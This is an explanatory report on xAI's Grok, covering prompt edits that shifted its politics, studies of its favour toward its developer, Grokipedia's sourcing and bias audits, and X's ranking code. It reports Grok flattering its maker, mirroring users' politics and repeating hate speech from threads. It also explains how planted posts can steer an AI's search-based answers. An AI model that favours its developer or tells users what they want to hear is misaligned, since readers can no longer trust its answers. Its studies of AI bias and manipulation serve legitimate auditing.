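In the remaining incident, Grok answered "MechaHitler" when asked for its surname. According to xAI's account, reproduced in Willison (2025), Grok has no surname and its prompt did not supply one, so it searched the internet. There it found a joke about that name, which had gone viral after July 8.

In about a week, people turned Grok's replies into jokes, the jokes appeared in search results, and Grok based its new answer on those results. Grok was indirectly citing itself, because other people's posts had repeated its words. Even a search engine that ranked accurate pages first would have returned nothing better, because the web had no true answer to the question.

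xAI responded with another rule. For questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, outside sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted", and Grok should rely on what it already knows and avoid searching. xAI later extended the ban on searching to cases where the user asks for a search. The prompt that Kröger and Barkett reproduce also orders Grok to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar prior interactions" of its own that appear in search results.

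The rule can break the loop at the search step, which is enough for a question about Grok's surname. But it works only if the model recognises that a question is about itself. If someone asked which chatbot praised Hitler in July 2025, Grok could treat that as a question about the news. The rule also leaves the training data unchanged. A later model may have learned the joke from thousands of posts, and an instruction to trust its own knowledge would lead it back to the joke.

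The rule also excludes independent reporting, which is the best evidence available when a user asks whether Grok has ever spread antisemitism. Grok then has to answer from its training data, under instructions that its developer wrote. A narrower rule could have blocked memes about Grok's name while still allowing news reports about its behaviour.

### What prompt edits changed

Musk's views have also entered Grok's answers more directly, when he has objected to an answer and xAI has changed it. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". WBUR (2025) reported that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, which matched his own position.

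The New York Times tested such changes systematically in 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, the connection that software developers use. They repeated the questions with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May 16 prompt. Under the July 6 prompt, it replied that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

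By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. A version of Grok without xAI's public prompts gave more neutral answers. This is stronger evidence than users' screenshots because the reporters deliberately varied the prompt. It supports Lucas Hansen, an outside expert who told Fortune (2025) in early July that a prompt change had caused a rightward shift. xAI could shift Grok's answers with a few words, but the movement to the left suggests that it could not reliably control the direction.

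Outsiders can detect edits of this kind even when a company keeps its prompts secret. Kröger and Barkett put the same questions to a model before and after an edit, convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the lists. They then measure how far the two averages, μ₁ and μ₂, point in the same direction:

s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₂‖)

The test checks whether a low s could be due to chance by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recalculating s each time. It reports a change if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give an s as low as the original. For Grok 4, the researchers wrote a version of its prompt with a conservative Christian slant. The test flagged all 37 comparisons that involved the edited prompt and none of the 13 that did not.

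This kind of test can alert people that something has happened, but it gives them little information about what. Even a typing error in a prompt can trigger it, so someone still has to read the answers and judge whether they have shifted politically.

### Grok's answers in 2026

Finke and Casper tested whether models go easy on the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories, with 25 ways of asking about them. Other models then rated how favourable the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. Finke and Casper registered the main analysis in advance, so they could not choose the most striking one afterwards. In simplified form:

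rating = model + story + question + judge + θ × own + error

The first four terms adjust for generous models, unusually damning stories, leading questions and lenient judges. The variable "own" marks whether the story concerns the model's developer, and θ is the extra favour that the developer gets. A θ of 1 would mean complete favour for the developer and none for anyone else.

| Developer | θ | 95% confidence interval |
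| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.135 to +0.161 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.065 to +0.099 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.031 to +0.064 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.023 to +0.048 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to +0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to +0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to +0.002 |

xAI's value is the largest by some way, and amounts to about 0.6 of a point on the judges' scale. Owning a platform cannot be the general explanation, since Google and Meta own very large ones and their models showed no significant favour, while Anthropic's did without one. Among xAI's models, Grok 4.20 scored +0.183, and Grok 4.3 and Grok Build 0.1 each scored +0.130.

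One of the stories was a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts on Israel and Gaza. When asked how a reader should change their dealings with xAI in response, Grok 4.3 advised "No changes needed" and called the behaviour a "transient reasoning quirk". Finke and Casper picked that answer because it was exceptionally favourable.

The paper suggests three possible causes of the favouritism: a developer may intend it, may produce it by accident, or may train a model that develops it as a goal of its own. The data cannot distinguish between these. At each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest model showed the least or tied for the least. This might mean that favouritism is declining, or that newer models more often detect that they are being tested.

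*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. Scripted users revealed their politics over several messages, asked whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Answers were scored from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal). When Grok 3 took a position, it roughly agreed with each side, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still agreed with strong conservatives, averaging 0.83, but no longer with strong liberals, with whom it averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 depending on how often they had pressed.

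A simple average that counts refusals as 5 hides this, because the two versions score 5.10 and 4.72 and both look centrist. The evidence is limited, though, because Grok 4.3 refused to take a position in 85 percent of its abortion answers. Timoneda adds that the change matches Musk's public statements, but that nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended it.

On climate change, Grok 4.3's answers averaged 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, and 6.78 when the user was a strong sceptic. The scores of four of the other five systems barely changed.

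In other studies, how much Grok differs from other models depends on the subject. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compares Grok with five other models on 107 propositions from the Swedish election and finds that Grok's positions are the least similar to the rest. On repealing the country's Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored +1.92, close to the +2 of two right-wing parties, while the other models averaged +0.79. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), Grok 4.3 responds much like OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on Ukraine, but accepts pro-Israel framings more readily and pro-Palestinian ones less readily.

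These results show a distinctive slant in 2026 models, but not that Grok still looks up Musk's views, because none of them comes from examining its searches. In February 2026, xAI's prompt for Grok 4.2 still barred it from searching for Musk's beliefs when a user wanted a personal opinion on a contentious topic "that does not require search". The ban didn't cover the many contentious questions that do require a search, and Musk has usually posted about those.

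### Posts that outsiders plant

Anyone with an X account can write text that may reach Grok. The quickest way is to post in a thread where Grok is replying, as the July 8 replies showed. Grok can also find a post later through search, when somebody asks a question that matches it. Training data are harder to influence, because developers filter them and a few posts have little effect among trillions of tokens.

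Search is weakest where few people have written about a subject. If p planted posts and g genuine ones match a query, and the search picks among them at random, the planted share of the results is

p / (p + g)

Fifty planted posts make up 0.5 percent of the matches if there are also 10,000 genuine posts, and 71 percent if there are only 20. Real search engines rank posts rather than picking them at random. Ranking by engagement favours well-known accounts, but also anyone who can fake popularity.

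There was almost no genuine information about Grok's surname for it to find. The people who spread the joke influenced Grok's later answers with no evident plan to do so. A deliberate campaign about a new rumour or a little-known person would also have little genuine information to compete with.

The closest thing to an official finding about users steering Grok is xAI's report on July 8. xAI concluded that the bot had reinforced leanings that users introduced, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". The report shows that users can steer Grok this way, but it gives no success rate and doesn't separate organised manipulation from people provoking the bot for fun. A firm can also have this problem with a platform it doesn't own, as Google did when its AI answer about the Jake Paul fight drew on a satirical Facebook post.

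A platform's owner has better tools against posts planted to influence an AI's answers than an outside AI developer, which usually sees only the posts themselves. X can check when accounts were created, whether they act together and where their likes come from. It can delete the posts, close the accounts, or hide both from Grok's search but not from people. It can also label everything Grok wrote, so that Grok doesn't treat its old replies as independent evidence when it searches.

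SpaceX has less incentive than an outside developer to keep planted material out of its model's answers. An outside developer can stop using a platform full of such material, whereas SpaceX presents X's posts as Grok's main advantage over rivals. Aggressive filtering would shrink that advantage and could also reduce the activity that X sells to advertisers. Grok's public replies also make manipulation easier, because a manipulator can see at once whether an attempt has worked.

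None of these tools would screen out posts by Musk, who owns X. His account is genuine, long-established and popular, so a filter for fake accounts would let his posts through, and any extra reach that X gives them would raise them in a search ranked by engagement. Limiting his influence on Grok would take a separate rule, written by a company he controls.

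## Grokipedia: an AI-written encyclopedia that AI systems cite

Grok writes Grokipedia's articles, whereas the posts it receives through X are mostly written by others. The articles are on the open web, where Grok and its rivals can find them and cite them as a reference work. Outsiders can study this connection more closely than most because anyone can download the articles and compare them with Wikipedia's.

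### How Grok writes and edits the articles

xAI launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, with 885,279 articles, about 12 percent of the number on English Wikipedia. By August 2026 the site's landing page gave a total of over 6 million, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*.

Grok started from Wikipedia, whose licence allows copying with attribution. Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete" (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*).

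*What did Elon change?* compared the articles in both encyclopedias chunk by chunk to see how much Grok had changed, using the same kind of similarity score that Kröger and Barkett used to detect prompt edits. The 56 percent of Grokipedia articles with a footer crediting Wikipedia scored 0.90 on average, where 1 means identical, and the rest scored 0.77. These scores are less close to identical than they sound, because even articles on unrelated subjects score well above zero on such measures. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, a study for the marketing-software firm Ahrefs, Law (2026) got 0.79 for articles on the same topic and about 0.62 for randomly mismatched ones.

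Some articles without the footer are still copies of Wikipedia's. One about an Indian power station, for example, repeats Wikipedia's typing error "Commissioned on 1996". But Grok was more likely to rewrite articles on controversial subjects. The footer was missing from 93 percent of articles on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, compared with 44 percent of all articles. An average over the whole site therefore understates how much Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia on politics.

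Almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year, and they argue about changes in public. Grokipedia's readers can only highlight a passage and suggest a correction, which Grok then approves or rejects. In the site's first months, Grok decided half of all suggestions within about three minutes. In *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News* (Savage, 2026), an experienced Wikipedia editor who had submitted more than 100 suggestions says the job is to persuade the AI to change its mind. Savage had found an entry that got the biographical facts right but based its criticism on articles that don't exist.

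Grok also made a growing share of the suggestions, and CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported that it made more than three-quarters of them. On January 31, a day after the release of a batch of files about Jeffrey Epstein, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him. When one model writes the article, proposes the correction and rules on it, it can miss the same mistake at every step.

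Adair, a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him, which was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him has none. A second Grokipedia article merges him with a dead baseball player of the same name. Adair still thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from the project, because Grok is good at finding details on obscure websites and sometimes adds needed balance.

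### Five months without edits

In the summer of 2026 DiResta and Robertson noticed suggested edits that had been pending for more than six weeks. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, they submitted an uncontroversial edit saying that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, but it also stayed pending. They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions from the previous three months. The last decisions dated from around April 24, and 13,002 suggestions were pending. About 480 pages had archived copies from before and after that date, and none of their text had changed.

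Nearly all the suggestions were factual updates, and Grok had been accepting about three-quarters of those until it stopped, so spam doesn't explain the halt. Adair writes that editing resumed in late September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok was again checking entries and processing readers' suggestions. A redesigned version 0.3 followed, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026).

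DiResta and Robertson also found signs of a mass rewrite on March 14. It seems to have broken the links between suggestions and the passages they referred to, and many accepted edits were then relabelled as rejected in the public log. Nine of ten early edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, though the article seems to contain them. The log is the main public record of how Grok runs the encyclopedia, but an auditor can't assume it is accurate.

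### The sources behind the articles

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of frequently discussed sources, graded by reliability. *What did Elon change?* used the list to compare Wikipedia with the newly launched Grokipedia.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
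| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Among Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics, 21.7 percent cited a blacklisted source. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

Wikipedia's editors, whom Musk accuses of bias, wrote the list, so the study repeated the comparison with reliability scores that combine several outside ratings. Sites in the upper part of that scale received 27.4 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's, so the gap persists. Most of the sources on either site have no rating.

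Grokipedia also cited 1,050 conversations with Grok that people had shared on X. In one, a user asked Grok to dig up dirt on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. Grok produced material it labelled "some solid, some speculative", and a claim from that chat appears near the start of Verhofstadt's article, with the chat as its source. This is self-citation, but a reader who doesn't open the link sees only an ordinary footnote and not the user's hostile request.

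### Two audits of politicians

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four AI models (Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral) judge the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about people who had served in governments around the world. Each model rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). On average, they rated 39 percent of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7 percent of Wikipedia's as biased. All four found more bias in Grokipedia, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings.

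The researchers then compared the ratings with experts' scores of each politician's party on nine scales. With the other scales held constant, politicians' Grokipedia ratings were 0.22 points more favourable for each standard deviation their party was further to the economic right. Wikipedia had no significant lean on economics. Politicians from parties more liberal on gay and transgender rights had more favourable ratings on Wikipedia and less favourable ones on Grokipedia. Ideology accounted for 22 percent of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6 percent in Wikipedia's.

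The judges' instructions took their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's own policy, which might have biased the comparison. When the researchers deleted the definition and retested 100 pairs, 86 percent of the ratings stayed exactly the same. A bigger concern is that the judges disagreed widely about where bias begins, with DeepSeek rating 87 percent of articles neutral and Claude 25 percent. Nobody has checked the ratings against human readers either, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

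*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) uses a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to measure the political lean of biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians. For each sentence, the classifier estimates the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. For example, Wikipedia states that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a bill restricting abortion, and Grokipedia's sentence adds that he is a "longstanding pro-life advocate". The estimated probability of a conservative author is nearly 0 for Wikipedia's sentence and nearly 1 for Grokipedia's.

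In February 2026, 89 percent of the Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. The Democrats' average barely moved. That looks like favour for one party, but the politicians' voting records suggest another explanation. For 1,022 people who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos used DW-NOMINATE, a score computed from recorded votes that runs from about −1 for the most liberal members to +1 for the most conservative. In November, Wikipedia's lean rose by 0.210 for each unit of this score, and Grokipedia's rose by 0.437, about twice as steeply. The difference between the two encyclopedias is

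shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × score

A Republican at +0.5 moves 0.18 to the right. A Democrat at −0.6 moves 0.07 to the left, and one at −0.3 doesn't move at all. In the Democratic average, the leftward shifts of liberals and the rightward shifts of moderates therefore cancel out. The ratio is close to two within each party as well, so Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum. If Grok simply favoured Republicans, moderate and hardline Republicans should move right by about the same amount. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

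The 0.067 deserves more attention than the researchers give it. It means that a politician in the middle of the scale moves right, so Grokipedia has some rightward tilt in addition to the stretching. But the middle of a voting scale is not a natural definition of neutrality, and the average shift was only 0.002 across all 98,013 biographies the researchers could match, which include people who aren't politicians.

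They also tested for Musk's influence directly. His political committee, America PAC, spent at least $100,000 in races involving 27 of the Republicans. Their biographies shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference of 0.016 has a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.039 to 0.072, so the data rule out a large extra rightward shift for Musk's candidates but not a small one. The test also would not detect a slant towards his opinions, such as those on immigration or gender, if it applied to every politician alike.

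The classifier cannot tell whether an author is taking a side or describing one. Wikipedia's slope shows the problem, since an accurate account of a conservative's career contains conservative positions. Because the lean is an average over sentences, Grok could raise it by replacing sentences about a senator's childhood with sentences about abortion votes. The result held among the pairs of articles closest in length, which answers the objection that Grokipedia's articles are just longer, but doesn't rule out a difference in what they cover. People would have to read and label the sentences to determine which ones take a side.

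The two audits don't quite agree. If Grok wrote about everyone as a supporter would, left-wing politicians would get flattering articles too, but Vlahos and colleagues found that Grokipedia favoured the economic right. Their sample was global and their judges rated whole articles, which may explain the difference. Neither study had another company's model write the same biographies, so it is unclear how much of the slant is particular to xAI.

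### How often other models cite it

Law counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in Ahrefs' own collection of AI prompts and answers, compared with 24.9 million of Wikipedia. Most of the Grokipedia citations came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Ahrefs' tool doesn't track Grok, so the count includes only AI systems from companies with no stake in Grokipedia. Koch and Posztos report the figure as about 356,000 by March 2026, citing DiResta and Robertson, who credit Ahrefs.

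Law estimates that Wikipedia gets 1,615 times as many page views from search engines as Grokipedia but only 70 times as many AI citations. Per page view from search, Grokipedia therefore gets about 23 times as many AI citations as Wikipedia, and people may see its claims more often in chatbot answers than on the site. Law also gives a rate of 0.48 citations per Grokipedia page, but bases it on 737,930 pages, fewer than the site had at launch. The same number of citations across 6 million pages would be about 0.06 per page.

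The March figure may also have been a peak. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) reported in April that the site's presence in AI Overviews, AI Mode and ChatGPT had surged and then fallen heavily.

Grokipedia is one of many AI-written sites that AI search draws on. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI products and ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It flagged about 16 percent of the pages. The share was 27.8 percent for Copilot, 14.7 for Gemini, 9.4 for Perplexity and 7.3 for ChatGPT. In tests, Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31 percent of 105 articles from sites known for publishing AI text. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written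 pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23 percent. The flagged pages came from 1,754 websites, most of which had only one flagged page. Mistakes can differ across these pages, whereas a slant in Grok can affect millions of Grokipedia articles at once.

The audit left out Grok, which can reach Grokipedia's pages through web search. Developers can also collect those pages as training data, and models trained on their own output can get worse.

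### Citation and influence

Citation counts and server logs can't show whether Grokipedia changed an answer. PPC Land reports that the search-data firm SISTRIX rejects the common assumption that a page must have contributed to an answer because an AI system fetched it. Grokipedia's effect is also hard to isolate because so much of its content comes from Wikipedia. A model that cites Grokipedia for a queen's date of birth would probably have given the same date without it.

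The repeated-run test that would settle whether Musk's posts sway Grok would work for live search here too. In half the runs, researchers would swap the Grokipedia page for another page on the subject and leave the other search results alone. For a claim that appears only on Grokipedia,

influence = P(claim in answer | page included) − P(claim in answer | page replaced)

If the claim appeared in 40 of 100 answers with the page and 2 of 100 without it, the influence would be 38 percentage points. An influence of zero would mean that the page was cited but had no effect on how often the claim appeared.

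Mistakes unique to Grokipedia are good markers for tracing a chatbot's claims back to it. A chatbot that credited PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, with 19 years in minor league baseball would almost certainly have got that from Grokipedia, directly or at second hand. That mistake is a less useful marker now that Adair has repeated it in an article to mock it. Researchers would do better to collect errors that nobody has written about.

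Firms such as Ahrefs store old AI answers, so researchers could test the effect of the March 14 rewrite without a new experiment. If answers changed soon after that date on subjects where Grokipedia's text had changed, but not on other subjects, Grokipedia would be the likely cause, provided that Wikipedia and the news hadn't changed in the same way.

To test whether models learn Grokipedia's mistakes in training, researchers would turn off search and compare models with different training cutoffs. Gemini 3 Pro's training data end in January 2025, nine months before Grokipedia existed, so it can't have learned the encyclopedia's mistakes that way. Grok 4.5's data run to June 2026. If Grok 4.5 repeated those mistakes and models with earlier cutoffs didn't, it would have learned them from the encyclopedia's text or copies of it.

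## How language models rank the posts people see

Grok can also affect people on X who never ask it a question or open Grokipedia. X opens by default on For You, a feed that mixes posts from accounts people follow with posts from other accounts. The model that orders those posts runs on software adapted from Grok, and a separate language model reads posts and labels them. People have called both models "Grok", but only the labelling model is an obvious route for a chatbot's opinions to enter the feed.

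### One post's path through the feed

X published much of the code behind its For You feed on August 13, 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through whose author used AI to trace that code, describes how X decides, for example, whether a woman who opens the app sees a reporter's post that her city's council has voted to close the main library.

X first gathers a few thousand candidates. If the woman follows the reporter, the post comes from a store of recent posts called Thunder. If she doesn't, it has to turn up in a search of strangers' posts. According to *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), X's guide to an earlier version of the code, that search uses two neural networks. One converts the woman and her past reactions into a list of numbers, u, and the other converts each post into a list, v. X keeps the posts with the largest values of

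u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …

A post that misses this cut has no chance of appearing, however well it would have ranked.

X then looks up information about each candidate, such as whether the author is verified and how long a video lasts. It removes duplicates, posts the woman has already seen, and posts by people she has blocked.

The ranking model, Phoenix, makes about sixty predictions for each remaining post. Most are probabilities that this woman will take a given action, such as liking the post, copying its link or reporting it. Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates, so the score stays valid when those candidates change. X stores scores for three minutes and can reuse them if she refreshes the feed.

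X combines the predictions into one score and adjusts it by fixed rules. Posts from strangers keep 75 percent of their score, and so do replies and reposts from accounts she follows. If the reporter has several posts in the pool, X multiplies each post's score by

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

where k is the number of the reporter's posts that rank above it. The second post keeps 62.5 percent of its score and the third 43.75 percent. Another rule can lift a little-seen post by a small account to around 15th place.

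The top 50 posts then go through visibility rules, which can remove a post or put a warning in front of it. The feed shows 35 posts, so the rules can remove up to 15 without leaving gaps. X is stricter with posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow, and skips 26 of the checks if the woman follows the reporter. A spam filter that wrongly flags the library post could therefore hide it from people who don't follow the reporter while followers still see it, and the reporter might not notice.

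Finally, X adds advertisements. Its software identifies which posts are safe to place beside an ad, and may rearrange posts so that each ad appears next to safe ones. Advertisers' preferences can therefore change the order of posts after the ranking is finished.

### How the weights decide the order

Before the adjustments, the score is the usual weighted sum of predicted reactions:

S = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Phoenix learns to estimate the probabilities, p, from users' behaviour, but people at X choose the weights, w.

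The table compares the library post with a photo of a cat. All the probabilities and weights in it are invented.

| | Cat photo | Library post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a like | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 2 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 10 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The cat post ranks higher with the first set of weights, and the library post ranks higher with the second. The order flips when a reply counts for more than five likes, since 0.20 + 0.01w equals 0.05 + 0.04w when w is 5. An owner who wants more discussion or argument in the feed can get it by changing one number, without retraining the model or selecting individual posts.

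*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the weights in the August code as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for a copied link. A reply therefore counts ten times as much as a like, and the library post would outscore the cat photo, 0.225 to 0.15. For original posts between people who follow each other, X raises the reply weight to 20.

Unwelcome reactions have large negative weights: −31.2 for blocking the author, −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the chance that this viewer will react that way, and the average chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than the chance of a like. X explained this in a note in the code the day after the code came out, correcting people who had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Even a small chance of a report can still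 change the order of posts. If Phoenix estimated a 1 in 2,000 chance that the woman would report the library post, the post's score would drop by 0.117, putting it below the cat photo.

X also changes its weights. In 2023, its documentation gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the post's author engaged with the reply. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that X had already updated the file of weights once, soon after releasing it, and that platforms often adjust such numbers. On October 20, 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced two changes to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies, so the August weights may already be out of date.

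### Two models that share Grok's name

Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network that chatbots use. X adapted Phoenix's software from Grok-1, an early model that xAI had made public, but Phoenix learns to predict what someone will do with a post, rather than predicting text as a chatbot does. A trial version that X released in May 2026 has only two layers, very few for a language model.

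*x-algo*, an independent analysis of the May code, maintains that the ranking model doesn't receive the post's content. The model works from ID numbers for the user, the post and the author, which software converts into entries in a table of learned numbers. If this is right, a lean in Grok's answers towards closing libraries can't make Phoenix rank a post opposing the closures lower, because Phoenix doesn't have the words of the post.

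Phoenix can still favour one side of an argument if that side gets more reactions. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argues that populist and right-wing accounts benefit because insults and emotional posts provoke quick responses. If he is right, the bias comes from users' behaviour and X's weights, and would exist without a chatbot. Wiedemann calls the ranking model "Grok", so a reader could easily mistake his argument for a claim about the chatbot's politics.

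The labelling system, named Grox in the 2026 code, analyses what posts contain. Its tasks include detecting spam, sorting posts into categories and enforcing X's policies. Whether a language model labels a post as spam depends on its training and its prompt, just as a chatbot's answer does, so the same bias could appear in both.

The blogger onyxdigital, in *excluded to reduce gameability*, describes a case in the August code where a language model's classification affects ranking. The model flags likely spam in a thread of replies, several fixed checks confirm or reject each flag, and a confirmed flag changes the reply's ranking score. The checks limit the harm a biased model can do, because the model can't change a reply's score by itself. But they only examine replies that the model has flagged, so they wouldn't help if it missed spam from one political side.

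A labelling error can also affect more viewers than a bad prediction. Phoenix makes a separate prediction for each viewer, but in the code X released in 2025, Grok labelled each post once and X stored the result, so the same mistake affected every viewer's feed. Suppose two political camps each write 1,000 equally good posts, and the model wrongly marks 40 from one camp and 20 from the other as spam. If X hides marked posts from strangers, the first camp has twice as many posts wrongly hidden, and nobody could tell from their own feed.

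Researchers could test for this with pairs of posts that differ only in which politician or company they criticise. SpaceX would be an obvious company to include because Finke and Casper found that Grok is unusually favourable to its developer. The test would be simple to run with access to the labelling model and its prompts, but outsiders don't have that access.

A tool that X began testing in August may partly help them. Social Media Today reported that the tool lets a random group of users whose accounts are at least a year old download the labels that X has applied to their accounts and posts over the past month. Volunteers could pool their files and compare how often each side receives a label. But Antipov describes the files as summary statistics, so they may not show which post received which label.

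### An audit of the 2025 code

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), researchers at the University of St. Gallen, examined how much of X's ranking an outsider can follow from published code. They audited an update that X released in September 2025 in twitter/the-algorithm, a public repository separate from the one that holds the 2026 code.

The release has about 615,000 lines, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from what users see. They listed the components that X had described as new or in use, then started at the code that assembles the finished feed and traced each decision back to the model, setting or data behind it. They also checked that the current feed still used the code they were reading. They stopped tracing a decision when they found its source in the release, or when the code relied on something X had kept private.

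They graded each component by how much an outsider can learn about it. The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours got the top grade, because both the rule and the number are in the code. The discount for strangers' posts got the second, because the code gives 0.75 but X can override it while the system is running. Grok's labels got the third, because an outsider can see the code fetch a label and act on it but can't see how Grok arrived at it. The bottom grade went to components such as a list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the pool of candidates. The code names the list but doesn't show who or what compiles it.

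In the 2025 design, the code attaches 13 pieces of information from Grok to each post when X switches the feature on. They include warnings for gore, adult content, spam and violence, a low-quality flag, a "slop" score and the post's main topic. Four filters can remove posts based on the warnings. The ranking model and one of the score adjustments also use the labels, so Grok could influence the ranking of posts that weren't removed.

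The release doesn't define spam, slop or low quality, and a label's name can mislead. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Muse's list of blocked news outlets, which Meta's agent receives under the name "safety blocklist".

One of Grok's 13 labels records whether a post leans left, leans right or is neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label "does not affect the recommendations", and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input that used it. But X's software can count how many left, right and neutral posts it served to each viewer and log the totals with the viewer's user ID. This logging is off by default, and the code can't show whether X turned it on. With those logs, X could directly measure the political balance of its feed, which outsiders have to estimate, and build a record of the political leaning of the posts each person sees.

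Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where code in use depends on something that X left out of the release. Both ranking models are missing, as are the prompts behind Grok's labels and the settings that determine which components run. The missing weights may matter most. The code has placeholders for 30 weights, each with a default value of 0.0. Every post would score zero with those values, so X must use others, and the release doesn't show which reactions X rewards.

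A ranking model can also learn a preference that was once written in the code. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of posts from authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 version no longer applies those multipliers, but its ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status. The model may have learned to favour paying authors, penalise them or ignore the checkmark. To find out, someone would have to run it on the same posts with and without the checkmark.

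The release also contains three pipelines from 2023 that the feed no longer uses, with 36 references to settings that X has since deleted. One of those settings had let verified authors' posts skip a filter. If the researchers had not checked which code the feed still used, they would have reported missing pieces in a system that X had already retired.

Reading code cannot establish what X actually runs, as Bekavac and Mayer themselves say, and this limit applies equally to the August release. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised in July 2026 to publish all of X's code and invite outsiders to verify that the running system matches it. That verification would be more useful than another release of code alone.

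### How the 2026 releases differ

In January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a new repository, xai-org/x-algorithm. Bekavac and Mayer left it out because they had already begun their analysis and X's help pages still pointed to the old repository. Their list of 13 dead ends and their finding that ranking ignored the political label therefore don't describe the newer code.

| Release | Ranking model | Weights | Labels from a language model |
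| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | Navi, with an early Phoenix switched off by default | 30, all set to 0.0 | 13 per post, off by default; prompts missing |
| January 2026 | Phoenix | Missing | Labelling service missing |
| May 2026 | Phoenix, with a small trial model | Missing | Grox included |
| August 2026 | Phoenix, with production code | Published | Grox included; prompts missing |

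The 2025 system fed its ranking model many signals that engineers had designed, such as a reputation score based on who follows whom. In the new guide, X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", leaving Phoenix to learn from users' past reactions. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the January code didn't offer the kind of transparency they needed. Leibniz-HBI noted that the weights and training data were missing.

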